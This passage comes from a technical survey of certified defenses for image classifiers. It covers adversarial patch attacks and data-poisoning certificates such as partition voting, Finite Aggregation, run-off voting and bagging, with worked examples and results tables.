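They also attacked 500 images with 32 × 32 patches, which fooled the undefended classifier every time. MRCert returned the right answer for 49.0% and certified about half of those. PatchCURE returned the right answer for 62.2% but could not certify any of them. MRCert is therefore worth its lower accuracy only if a later step uses the certificate, for example by letting certified images skip a manual check. The certificate proves that the clean image would have received the same answer, which may still be wrong. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 34 hours on one GPU, or about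 2.4 seconds each.

### Stickers of unknown size and shape

If a 75 cm traffic sign fills the picture, a 32-pixel patch corresponds to a sticker about 11 cm wide. An attacker could use a larger one. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, object that certified defenses need to know the patch size, which a real defender cannot know. They estimate it by shrinking the masks until no mask hides the whole patch. The estimate assumes that any visible pixel of the patch is enough to fool the classifier. An attacker can break this assumption by adding a harmless border to the patch, and the method would then underestimate the patch's size.

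The defenders' reply is that one trained model can certify many sizes. This is literally true for Smoothed ViT, as it was for the original strip voting. PatchCleanser can keep its classifier but has to fix the size of its masks in advance, and it guarantees nothing against a patch that doesn't fit the masks. The certified accuracies on ImageNet were:

| Patch | Smoothed ViT | PatchCleanser, masks chosen for this size |
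|---|---|---|
| 1% of the picture | 43.8% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 38.3% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 34.3% | 59.0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels (8%) | – | 46.1% |
| 112 × 112 pixels (25%) | impossible | 20.5% |

With 19-pixel strips, even a unanimous vote cannot certify a patch more than 94 pixels wide. PatchCleanser can certify wider patches, and masks sized for a large patch also cover every smaller one. A defender who expects 11 cm stickers but prepares for 21 cm loses 16 points of certified accuracy and very little clean accuracy. Clean accuracy stays above 80% even for the largest patch in the table. The reply therefore holds when the defender is moderately uncertain about the sticker's size, but not when the sticker covers a quarter of the sign.

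Letting the attacker choose the patch's shape lowers certified accuracy about as much. Xiang and colleagues considered an attacker who may use any rectangle covering up to 1% of the picture, from a thin line across the whole image to a square. Six mask shapes are enough to cover all of these rectangles. On 500 test images, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% for squares alone to 49.8% for all of the rectangles.

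### Several stickers at once

The stop-sign attack by Eykholt and colleagues used several stickers, while the standard certificate assumes a single patch. Double masking can handle two patches if each mask is replaced by a pair of masks, but certification then has to check every set of up to four masks. With 36 masks, that is 66,711 sets, compared with 666 for one patch. Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% of ImageNet images against two patches that each cover 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% against one patch covering 2%. The attacker controls the same number of pixels in both cases, so the drop comes from splitting them between two places.

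In *Filtered-ViT*, Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025) criticize the assumption that an attacker uses only one patch. They placed one to four patches in the corners of ImageNet images, each covering 1% of the image. The robust accuracy of Smoothed ViT fell from 43.8% with one patch to 31.2% with four. Their defense, which smooths the image with a filter before the strip vote, fell from 53.2% to 46.3%.

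The criticism is fair, but Filtered-ViT does not come with a proof for several patches. Its filter computes each pixel's new value from its weighted neighbors, so a patch affects pixels outside its borders. The weights can also depend on an attention map of the image, which a patch might change far from its own location. Unless someone proves a bound on these effects, the strip count no longer limits the damage. The reported clean accuracies are also odd. For Smoothed ViT they drop from 77.8% to 63.3% as patches are added, but a fixed classifier's accuracy on unattacked images can't depend on the attack. Double masking with pairs of masks is the better choice for a defender who needs a guarantee against two patches and has enough compute.

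### Rotation, lighting and cameras

A rotated, faded or shadowed sticker is still covered as long as it fits inside the certified square. A square turned by 45 degrees needs a box 1.4 times as wide, so the certificate for an 11 cm square covers a square sticker at any angle only if the sticker is less than about 8 cm wide. Blur and resizing also spread the sticker's colors into neighboring pixels, so the defender has to measure the sticker's size in the image the classifier receives.

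Lighting that changes the rest of the scene, however, produces a new clean image, and the certificate for the old one doesn't apply. A car approaching a sign takes many pictures, at different distances and angles, and each would need its own certificate. If the photographs in a test set don't resemble what the car's camera sees, the certified accuracy on that set doesn't predict how many of the car's pictures are safe. Saxena and colleagues used only digital patches and left physical stickers to future work.

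### From classifiers to object detectors

Before a car can classify a sign, an object detector has to find it in the camera image, and a patch can make the detector miss it altogether. ObjectSeeker (2022), by Chong Xiang and colleagues, addresses this hiding attack. It draws horizontal and vertical lines across the image and, for each line, makes two copies of the image, each with one side blanked out. A patch that lies entirely on one side of a line disappears from one of the two copies, whatever its size or shape. ObjectSeeker runs an ordinary object detector on all the copies and merges the boxes it finds.

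This removes the need to guess the patch size, but the guarantee is narrower than for a classifier. It covers patches that hide objects, but not patches that make the detector report false ones. It is also harder to obtain when the patch is on the object itself, such as a stop sign, because blanking out the patch also removes part of the object.

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) covers an intermediate task, in which a classifier lists everything in a picture without locating it. The defense treats each possible label as a separate yes-or-no question and applies double masking to each one.

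## Training a classifier with a guarantee against poisoned data

Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi published in 2020, splits a training set into disjoint partitions, trains a separate network on each, and classifies images by a vote among the networks. An inserted sample enters only one partition, so it can change at most one vote. The reasoning is the same as for strips of an image, with the training set replacing the image and poisoned samples replacing the sticker. The method certified at least half of the test images against the insertion or deletion of about 500 training images on MNIST, but only nine on CIFAR-10.

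### What the attacker may change

Many systems learn from data that strangers supply. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter, which an attacker can corrupt by flagging legitimate emails as spam. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) points out that an attacker can add samples by creating a user account, but must break into the system to change existing ones.

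Levine and Feizi measure the size of an attack by counting the samples in the symmetric difference between the clean and poisoned training sets, meaning those that are in one set but not the other. Inserting or deleting a sample adds one to the count, and altering a sample adds two, because it amounts to deleting the original and inserting a new version. If the clean set is {a, b, c} and the attacker changes b to b′ and adds d, the symmetric difference is {b, b′, d} and the attack has size three.

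### Average accuracy and single predictions

Steinhardt and colleagues had already published a different kind of guarantee. Their defender first removes outliers, or samples too far from the center of their class, and then trains a linear classifier on the rest. For such a defense, they compute an approximate upper limit on the average test loss that any attack can cause by adding a given number of samples. With added poison equal to 30% of the clean data, the limit on the error rate was 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and 10% for telling dogs from fish in photographs.

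Those limits hold for a defender who knows the true class centers. A real defender has to estimate the centers from data that may contain poison, and the attacker can place samples that shift the estimates. With 30% poison, this raised the error rate on 1s and 7s from 1% to 40%. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23% even when the defender knew the true centers.

The method also assumes that the average loss on the test data is close to the loss on the clean training data, and that removing outliers from the clean data hardly changes the model. It requires a convex loss, which rules out deep networks. Because it also requires a clean copy of the data, Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing defenses at the design stage.

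A guarantee on the average error rate does not specify which inputs will be misclassified. If it allows an error rate of 7%, an attacker can try to choose the 7%. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider this unacceptable for decisions about loans or parole, where each person needs a correct answer. They published the first certificate for single predictions against poisoning, but it covered only changed labels and linear classifiers. Deep Partition Aggregation certifies single predictions of deep networks and covers arbitrary changes to the training samples.

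### The procedure

1. Choose the number of partitions k and a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each sample into a whole number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up all the pixel values.
2. Divide the hash value by k. The remainder is the number of the sample's partition. With k = 50, an image whose pixel values add up to 312,417 goes to partition 17.
3. Sort the samples within each partition by their pixel values and labels.
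4. For each partition, set the random seed to the partition's number and train one network on that partition alone.
5. Run all k networks on a new image and count the votes. The class with the most votes wins, and in a tie the class that comes first in the list of classes wins.
6. Subtract the runner-up's votes from the winner's, and subtract one more if the runner-up would win a tie. Half of the result, rounded down, is the certified attack size.

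### What would void the proof

The hash value must depend only on the sample itself. If a program instead assigned samples to three partitions in turn, following their order in the data file, samples a to f would end up as {a, d}, {b, e} and {c, f}. If an attacker then inserted x after c, the partitions would become {a, x, f}, {b, d} and {c, e}. This single insertion changes all three partitions, so it could change every vote.

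The guarantee holds even if an attacker knows the hash function. The attacker could then choose which partition each poisoned image goes into, but the proof already assumes the worst case, in which each one goes into a different partition. The function only needs to spread the samples fairly evenly, so that no network gets too little data.

Training on a partition that the attacker has not changed must also produce exactly the same network as before. Suppose a program trains 50 networks in sequence and draws all its random numbers from a single stream. An extra image in partition 1 uses additional random numbers, for example for cropping, so all the later networks start from different weights. Resetting the seed before training each network prevents this, and sorting the samples removes any effect of their order in the file.

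Levine and Feizi give each network a different random seed because a common seed makes the networks' mistakes more alike. The effect was clearest on MNIST with 3,000 partitions, in the version of the method that defends against changed labels. With a common seed, individual networks were more accurate (59.3% against 57.7%), but their vote was less accurate (91.6% against 93.9%). One possible reason is that a common seed causes every network's few training images to be cropped in the same pattern.

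Fixed seeds alone don't make training on a GPU repeatable. *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the documentation for the deep learning library PyTorch, lists several other sources of randomness. One optional feature times several algorithms and picks the fastest, so timing noise can change the choice between runs. Some GPU operations add numbers in a varying order, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different results.

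PyTorch has a setting that forces deterministic algorithms and stops the program where none exists. A milder variant only prints a warning and continues with the nondeterministic code, which is not enough for a certificate. Even the strict setting does not guarantee identical results across PyTorch versions or types of hardware, so the certificate compares two training runs on the same system.

Preprocessing can also link the partitions. Image classifiers often subtract the average pixel value of the whole training set from every image, so one inserted image shifts that average and changes the input of every network. The training code that Levine and Feizi reused did this, and they changed it to compute the average separately for each partition. Removing outliers from the whole training set, or tuning the learning rate on it, would invalidate the proof for the same reason.

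Preprocessing each image independently preserves the guarantee. For traffic signs photographed in very different light, Levine and Feizi tried evening out the distribution of brightness within each image. With 50 partitions, this raised clean accuracy from 89.2% to 91.8% and the median certificate from 20 to 23.

### The theorem and its proof

Train the networks on a set T, and let n_c be the number that vote for class c on a given image. Suppose c wins. For each rival c′, let t_c′ be 1 if c′ would win a tie against c, and 0 otherwise. Define

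ρ = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + t_c′))/2⌋,

where the maximum covers all rivals and the brackets mean rounding down. The theorem states that the vote still returns c after training on any set U whose symmetric difference from T is at most ρ. The proof has three steps:

1. Let r be the symmetric difference between T and U. The hash function assigns each sample to one partition, whatever the other samples are. The r insertions and deletions therefore change at most r partitions.
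2. Every other partition contains the same samples in the same order, and its network trains with the same seed. The network is therefore identical and casts the same vote.
3. The rest is the same count as for strips. At most r votes change, so the lead over each rival shrinks by at most 2r, which is too little to overturn the result if r is at most ρ.

As with strip voting, the certificate also works when the attack may already have happened. If a company has trained on possibly poisoned data and the votes on an image give a certificate of nine, then training on the clean set would have given the same answer as long as the two sets differ by at most nine samples. But fewer images may be certified than in experiments, because those count votes after training on clean data.

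### A worked example with 50 networks

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each of 50 networks trains on about 1,000. Suppose 33 networks classify a new image as a cat, 14 as a dog, and three as something else. "Cat" leads "dog" by 19 votes, and half of that, rounded down, is 9. If "dog" won ties, the calculation would start from 18 and also give 9.

| Attack | Votes that can change | Worst possible result, cat to dog |
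|---|---|---|
| 9 insertions | 9 | 24 to 23 |
| 10 insertions | 10 | 23 to 24 |
| 4 altered images | 8 | 25 to 22 |
| 5 altered images | 10 | 23 to 24 |
| 9 changed labels | 9 | 24 to 23 |

Altering an image can change the sum of its pixel values and so move it to another partition. One network then loses a sample and another gains one, which is why the certificate covers only four altered images. It covers nine changed labels, because the pixel sum doesn't depend on the label, so the image stays in its partition and only one network's vote can change. The theorem by itself would cover only four changed labels, since a changed label also counts as two in the symmetric difference.

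As with patches, an attack larger than the certified size may still fail. For the attack to succeed, each of the ten inserted images would have to make a different network switch from "cat" to "dog", even though it is only one of about 1,000 images in that network's training data.

### Choosing the number of partitions

With k networks the lead is at most k, so no certificate can exceed k/2. An attacker who controls half of the networks can tie even a unanimous vote. Certifying larger attacks therefore requires more partitions, which leaves each network fewer training samples. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of 39,209 German traffic sign images in 43 classes:

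| Data set | Partitions | Images per partition | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
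| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

A network trained on only 20 handwritten digits is right about half the time, but the vote of 3,000 such networks is right 93.4% of the time because the wrong votes are spread over nine other digits. On CIFAR-10, the networks need more data. Going from 50 to 250 partitions raises the largest possible certificate from 25 to 125 but lowers the median certificate from 9 to 5, because the vote then classifies barely more than half of the images correctly. With 1,000 partitions it classifies fewer than half correctly, so the median certificate is undefined. Images that almost all the networks classify correctly can still get larger certificates from more partitions.

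The median guarantee covers 0.85% of the training set on MNIST, 0.018% on CIFAR-10, and 0.05% on traffic signs, where that is about 2% of an average class. A guarantee against nine images has limited practical value when the public can contribute data, because someone who can upload nine images can usually upload more. The defense also lowers accuracy a lot, as ordinary CIFAR-10 networks reach well over 90%.

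Each of the 3,000 MNIST networks took only 0.27 minutes to train on one GPU, or 13.5 hours in total, and many can train in parallel. The 50 CIFAR-10 networks took about 75 minutes in total. In a system that handles many images, classification is a larger computational burden than training, because every image has to go through all k networks.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate predictions require at least n training samples, no defense for a training set of N samples can tolerate more than some constant times N/n poisoned samples. With N/n partitions, each network gets the n samples it needs, and partition voting can tolerate at most half of N/n poisoned samples. If the conjecture is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defense, as long as the networks learn from as few samples as any method can. Wang and Feizi (2023),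 in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, use the same ratio to estimate how many networks a defender can train without losing accuracy.

When data is scarce, there may be no useful value of k. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies partitioning to networks that classify linked items, such as papers that cite each other. When the attacker can change both labels and links, each partition has so few of them that k can't go much above ten, and the vote then certifies hardly any predictions against even one change.

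A defender could also train each network on a random subset of the data, just as randomized ablation keeps random pixels. Levine and Feizi compare the two designs for MNIST with 50 labels per network and 200 changed labels. A random subset contains a changed label with probability

1 − C(59,800, 50)/C(60,000, 50) ≈ 15.4%.

With 1,200 disjoint partitions, the changed labels can affect at most 200 networks, or 16.7%, so the winner needs a lead of 33.3% of the votes instead of 30.8%. In return, the certificate is exact with 1,200 networks, while random subsets would require many more to estimate the vote shares precisely. Bagging, an older voting method that uses random subsets, has certificates based on such estimates.

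### A separate attack on every test image

Certified accuracy considers the attack on each test image separately. At attack size 10, the attacker may poison ten training samples to change the prediction on one image and ten different samples for the next. This suits an attacker who cares about a single decision, but it overstates the damage one poisoned training set can do to predictions on many images.

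Suppose an attacker can change the answer on image A only by poisoning partitions 1 to 10, and the answer on image B only by poisoning partitions 11 to 20. Ten insertions can change either answer but not both, yet certified accuracy at size 10 counts both images as errors. Test accuracy under any single attack of that size is therefore at least the certified accuracy and may be much higher. Collective certificates take advantage of this gap by bounding the damage to many images at once.

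### When the attacker can change only labels

Some developers collect the images themselves and rely on strangers only for the labels. Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised version of the method takes advantage of this by letting each network use all the images in the training set, but only the labels in its own partition. Changing one label still affects only one network, so the certificate uses the same formula, with changed labels replacing insertions and deletions.

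One benefit of trusted images is that the program can learn from all of them, before it sees any labels, which visual features distinguish one image from another. For MNIST, it trains a network to recognize how far an image has been rotated. For the other two data sets, it trains a network to match differently altered copies of the same image. The program does this once, and every voting network starts from the same features. With 1,000 partitions on CIFAR-10, each network has only 50 labels, but starting from these features raises its accuracy from 23.2% to 75.8%.

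The second benefit is equal partitions. The program sorts all the images by pixel values and deals them out in turn. An inserted image would ruin this scheme, as in the example with a to f, but here the attacker can't insert any. Hashing makes some partitions larger than others, and a network with too few samples loses more accuracy than one with extra samples gains. On MNIST with 3,000 partitions, sorting raised the median certificate from 606 to 645 labels. The results were:

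| Data set | Partitions | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 96.4% | 97.1% | 25 |
| GTSRB | 400 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

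On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 1,000 partitions now lowers accuracy by only two points and makes the median certificate more than 15 times as large. With 50 partitions, the listed median of 25 is the ceiling of k/2. Under the theorem, a unanimous vote gives a certificate of 25 only for the class that wins every tie and 24 for every other class, so the two listed medians of 25 appear to be one too high.

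The guarantee depends entirely on the images being trustworthy. One altered image could change the shared features, and with them every vote.

The earlier method of Rosenfeld and colleagues flips each training label at random with probability q and takes the majority answer over all the resulting classifiers. Training that many networks would be impractical, so they use a linear classifier on fixed features. Its output is a weighted sum of the training labels, which lets them bound the vote share with a formula instead of sampling. A certificate requires an extremely lopsided vote. With two classes and q = 0.12, a vote share of 99% certifies a prediction against only one changed label under their simpler formula. Certifying it against 175 would require a share within about 10⁻²³¹ of 1, which no realistic number of samples could establish.

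Partition voting certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 changed labels, compared with 175 for the earlier method of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Both methods used linear classifiers on features learned in the same way, so the improvement probably comes from the partitions rather than deeper networks. On MNIST, the earlier method certified the median test image against fewer than 200 changes, with a clean accuracy below 60%.

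The largest certificate in Levine and Feizi's paper is for telling 1s from 7s. They sorted the images into two clusters without using labels, then gave each of 13,007 very simple classifiers one labeled image. The classifiers' vote was right on 95.5% of test images, and every correct answer was certified against 5,952 changed labels, or 45.8% of the training set. This works because, unlike in most real tasks, the images separate almost perfectly without labels, so the labels only determine which cluster gets which name.

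All of these certificates assume that one changed label is enough to switch a network's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many changed labels each network can withstand, then find the fewest changes that would overturn the ensemble's vote. Suppose five networks vote 4 to 1. The attacker has to switch two of them, so the ordinary certificate covers 1 changed label. If the two easiest to switch need 6 and 9 changed labels, the attacker needs 15 and the certificate rises to 14.

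With classifiers trained to rely little on any single label, the median number of certified changes on CIFAR-10 was 219 with ten partitions and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it was 356 with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore question whether strong guarantees need so many partitions. The classifiers in these tests didn't need them, but 219 is still well below the 392 that Levine and Feizi reached with 1,000 partitions. The comparison also favors the newer method, because its median includes only correctly classified images.

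Partitioning is a handicap against very large attacks. A single classifier trained on all of CIFAR-10 still certified some images against 1,000 changed labels, while 1,000 partitions can never certify an image against more than 500. The calculation behind the single-classifier result is exact for infinitely wide networks but only approximate for real ones. For networks of ordinary width, Mohgaonkar and colleagues had to use an existing method with much looser bounds.

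## Raising the number of poisoned samples a vote can tolerate

More partitions leave each network with less data, so adding them soon stops enlarging the certificates. Two later methods from the Maryland group enlarge the certificates without reducing the data each network trains on. Finite Aggregation uses every training sample in several networks, and Run-Off Election holds a second vote between the two leading classes. Each method raises certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to about four percentage points. Using networks that can learn from less data helped much more, doubling the number of poisoned samples that partition voting tolerates on CIFAR-10.

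### Finite Aggregation

In partition voting, one poisoned sample controls one network, and the attacker can choose a network that voted for the winning class. Finite Aggregation ties each sample to a fixed group of networks. Some of these usually voted for other classes already, so the attacker gains less from them. Wang and colleagues build the ensemble as follows:

1. Choose k, which sets how much data each network gets, and d, the number of networks that use each sample.
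2. Hash every training sample into one of kd small buckets.
3. Send each bucket to d of the kd networks, following a fixed list of offsets. With offsets 0 and 3, for example, bucket 5 goes to networks 5 and 8.
4. Train each network on its d buckets, which hold 1/k of the data on average, and take a majority vote.

The program gives each bucket a power against each rival class. Every network that uses the bucket adds 2 to this power if it voted for the winner, 1 if it voted for a third class, and 0 if it voted for the rival. An attack on r samples reaches at most r buckets, so it cannot reduce the winner's lead over the rival by more than the sum of the r largest powers. The certificate covers r samples if, for every rival, that sum is at most the lead, or at most the lead minus one if the rival wins ties. With d = 1, this is the certificate for partition voting.

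Suppose six partitions produce three votes for "cat" and one each for "dog", "fox" and "owl", and "dog" wins ties. One insertion can turn a cat vote into a dog vote, so "dog" wins the 2–2 tie. With d = 2, suppose the 12 networks vote in the same proportions, with six votes for "cat" and two for each other class. If every bucket feeds one network that voted for "cat" and one that didn't, the worst insertion turns a cat vote and a fox vote into dog votes, and "cat" still wins by 5 to 4.

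With k = 50 and d = 32 on CIFAR-10, this calculation gave a larger certificate than the plain vote gap of the same 1,600 networks for 38% of test images, with an average increase of 1.18 samples on those images. The benefit is smallest for large attacks, because certifying an image against 20 poisoned samples requires a nearly unanimous vote, and almost every bucket then has nearly the maximum power.

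### Run-Off Election

A plain vote makes no use of how a network that voted for "fox" scored "cat" and "dog". Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, use those scores in a second round:

1. Each network votes for its highest-scoring class, and the two classes with the most votes advance.
2. Each network then votes for whichever of those two it scored higher. The class with more votes wins.

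For example, suppose 11 networks cast five votes for "cat", three for "dog", two for "fox" and one for "owl", and ties go to the class listed first. In a plain vote, two poisoned samples can make "dog" win by 5 to 3, so the certificate covers only one. If the three networks that voted for "fox" or "owl" all scored "cat" above "dog", "cat" wins the run-off by 8 to 3, and an attacker has to switch three votes to reverse that result.

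The certificate must also rule out less direct attacks. Suppose "cat" would beat "fox" by 8 to 3 and "owl" by 9 to 2 if either of them reached the run-off:

| Attack | What it requires | Poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" wins the run-off | Reversing 8 to 3 | 3 |
| "Fox" replaces "dog" and wins | Overtaking "dog" (1) and reversing 8 to 3 (3) | 3 |
| "Owl" replaces "dog" and wins | Overtaking "dog" (2) and reversing 9 to 2 (4) | 4 |
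| "Cat" misses the run-off | Two classes overtaking "cat" | 3 |

In the second and third rows, the same poisoned sample can help with both steps, so the proof uses the larger of the two steps' counts instead of their sum. In the last row, a switched cat vote can go to only one of the two classes that have to overtake "cat". It reduces cat's lead over that class by two and its lead over the other by one, and a short recursive calculation finds the fewest samples needed. The smallest attack across all the rows needs three samples, so the run-off certificate covers two.

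A run-off can also make an answer less robust. If "cat" would beat "fox" by only 6 to 5 in a run-off, one poisoned sample might change the result by switching one network's vote from "dog" to "fox", which puts "fox" in the run-off. If that network had scored "cat" above "fox" before the attack, "fox" would then win 6 to 5, while a plain vote would still return "cat".

### Results and costs on CIFAR-10

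An anonymous reviewer of the run-off paper proposed another use of extra computation, which is to train d networks on each partition with different random seeds and average their scores. The average then casts the partition's vote. Rezaei and colleagues call this boosted partition voting. The table shows certified accuracy by the number of poisoned samples, with d = 16 wherever a method uses d:

| Method | k = 50: 5 samples | 10 | 20 | k = 250: 10 samples | 20 | 50 |
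|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition voting | 58.1% | 46.4% | 19.4% | 44.3% | 34.0% | 13.6% |
| Finite Aggregation | 60.6% | 48.9% | 19.9% | 46.5% | 37.6% | 15.8% |
| Partition voting with run-off | 59.8% | 49.1% | 21.3% | 46.1% | 37.9% | 17.5% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 61.7% | 51.2% | 22.1% | 48.3% | 40.7% | 20.5% |
| Boosted partition voting | 61.0% | 50.9% | 26.0% | 45.5% | 36.4% | 16.6% |
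| Boosted partition voting with run-off | 61.9% | 52.7% | 27.5% | 46.9% | 39.5% | 19.8% |

When Rezaei and colleagues retrained the 50-partition ensemble 16 times, its certified accuracy varied by only about 0.2 points, so the improvements of two points or more are not training noise.

The run-off is the better first choice because it needs no extra training. With k = 250, training took about 3 hours on one GPU, while Finite Aggregation with d = 16 took 47.3 hours because it trains 4,000 networks. Finite Aggregation also has to run each new image through all 4,000 networks. The run-off needs only the usual 250 runs per image, since a single run gives a network's scores for every class. It lowers clean accuracy slightly because some networks that vote in the second round are unreliable on that image.

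The paper's largest reported improvement over Finite Aggregation comes almost entirely from boosting, which accounts for 27.0 points, while the run-off adds 0.7. This is for boosted partition voting plus a run-off, with k = 50, d = 32 and 20 poisoned samples. The boosted result is an outlier. Increasing d, the number of networks per partition, from 16 to 32 raised certified accuracy from 26.0% to 47.0% in this setting, but doubling d in the other reported settings changed it by less than one point. Averaging more networks is unlikely to explain a 21-point jump.

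### Bagging with random subsets

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a certificate for bagging, in which each network trains on s samples drawn at random with replacement from a training set of size N. If an attacker alters r samples, the probability that a subset contains at least one of them is 1 − (1 − r/N)^s. No class's vote share can change by more than this. Apart from a tiny rounding term, the answer is therefore safe as long as the winner's share p1 and the runner-up's share p2 satisfy

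p1 − p2 > 2(1 − (1 − r/N)^s).

For CIFAR-10 with N = 50,000, s = 500 and a lead of 0.5, the certificate covers 28 altered images. The proof allows randomness in training, so the developer doesn't have to make training exactly repeatable. An altered image also counts as one poisoned sample, rather than two as in partition voting.

The true shares are averages over all possible subsets, so Jia and colleagues estimate them from 1,000 networks. They allow a total failure probability of 0.1% over 10,000 test images and ten classes, which requires very cautious bounds for each image. If 700 networks vote for the winner and 200 for the runner-up, the observed lead is 0.5 but the guaranteed lead is only about 0.34. This lowers the certificate from 28 altered images to 18. A deployed service that keeps receiving new images would need increasingly cautious bounds, or its total failure probability would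 grow.

Wang and colleagues report that partition voting certifies over 46% of CIFAR-10 images against 10 poisoned samples and about 34% against 20. For bagging and a similar random method, the figures are below 40% and below 25%. The comparison somewhat favors partition voting, because the 10 poisoned samples in bagging's guarantee can all be alterations.

### One attack on many test images

*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) avoids the estimation error by certifying the particular subsets a developer has drawn. But random drawing can put one sample into many subsets, so a few poisoned samples may end up in the training data of more than half of the networks. With 50 networks on CIFAR-10, ordinary bagging had zero certified accuracy at five poisoned samples.

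Their remedy, hash bagging, uses a hash function to assign each training sample to at most one subset, then repeats this with other hash functions until there are enough subsets. The number and size of the subsets can then be chosen separately, but in their tests robustness peaked when the subsets covered the training set exactly once, which is ordinary partition voting. Overlap helps in Finite Aggregation because the design fixes which networks share a sample, whereas in hash bagging an attacker can look for a sample whose hash values place it in the most damaging combination of subsets.

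Chen and colleagues' second contribution, the collective certificate, limits how many answers a single poisoned training set can change. Consider three networks and three test images, with an attacker who controls one network:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | wrong | right | right |
| Network 2 | right | wrong | right |
| Network 3 | right | right | wrong |

The vote is right on every image by 2 to 1. The attacker could change the answer on any one image by controlling one of the two networks that are right on it, so none of the three answers can be certified individually. But controlling network 1 changes only the answers on images 2 and 3, and controlling either of the other networks also leaves one answer unchanged. At least one answer therefore stays right, although ordinary certified accuracy would count all three as errors.

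Finding the most damaging choice is an NP-hard integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each network. For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues therefore split the test images into small groups, allow the attacker the full budget in each group, and add up the damage. This overestimates the damage, so the guarantee remains valid. With 50 networks trained by hash bagging, this method raised certified accuracy from 58.6% to 61.5% against five poisoned samples, and from 47.1% to 51.1% against ten. They solved the problem exactly for a two-class data set about electricity prices. With 20 networks, one poisoned sample could change at most 85 of 10,000 predictions, while the limit was 142 when they considered each prediction separately.

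A collective certificate, like a guarantee on the average error rate, doesn't identify which answers are safe. It also applies only to the set of inputs used to calculate it.

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies a shared budget to classifiers that learn new classes from a few labeled examples. The method compares an image with those examples and with a text description of each class, and discards the largest and smallest distances to the examples. With four poisoned examples on a few-shot version of CIFAR, it reached 94% certified accuracy, compared with 37% for an earlier method that ignores the text. Some of that gain probably comes from the text, which the attacker cannot change in this threat model.

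### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

All these methods reach a limit when each network has too little data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes that every defense faces a similar limit. For a given test input, let n be the smallest number of clean samples from which some learning method gets the input right with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The conjecture is that, for any method trained on N samples, an attacker who knows the clean data distribution can reduce accuracy on that input to chance or below with, on average, at most a constant times N/n insertions and deletions. It excludes methods that ignore the data, such as one that always answers "cat".

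The paper analyzes three kinds of task:

- **Only the class names are unknown.** The learner can already sort images perfectly into c groups but doesn't know which name belongs to which group. It needs on the order of c samples to learn the right name. An attacker can exchange the labels of two groups, which affects about 2/c of the data, and the learner cannot tell that anything is wrong.
- **Every input is unrelated to the others.** With m possible inputs, the learner needs on the order of m samples before it is likely to have seen the one in question. That input makes up about 1/m of the training set, so the attacker only has to poison those copies.
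- **Each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points.** An input that lies almost equally close to two class centers needs more clean data, and an attacker can change its correct class by shifting one cloud slightly.

A more general argument starts from two possible data distributions that imply different answers for the same input. Their total variation distance, δ, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ samples to tell the distributions apart. An attacker can make N samples from one look exactly like N samples from the other by replacing a share δ of them on average. If δ is 0.01, the learner needs on the order of 100 samples, and the attacker has to replace an average of 500 out of 50,000.

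This argument doesn't prove the conjecture, because the learner may need far more than 1/δ samples. The result for bell-shaped clouds has the same gap, since it gives only a minimum for the number of clean samples.

The gap matters when labels are noisy. Suppose 55% of the labels for some input are "cat" and 45% are "dog", and the task is to return the more common label. The majority of a sample of about 165 labels is right 90% of the time, so n is about 165 and, with N = 50,000, N/n is about 300. But if all 50,000 labels are counted, "cat" leads by 5,000, so an attacker needs about 5,000 insertions to overturn the result. The discrepancy grows without limit as the labels approach an even split, so no single constant can work for every task. Partition voting would also be a poor choice here, because with 300 networks that are each right 90% of the time, the correct label leads by only 240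 votes, which gives a certificate of about 120. The conjecture is more plausible for tasks in which each input has an almost certain label, such as reading traffic signs.

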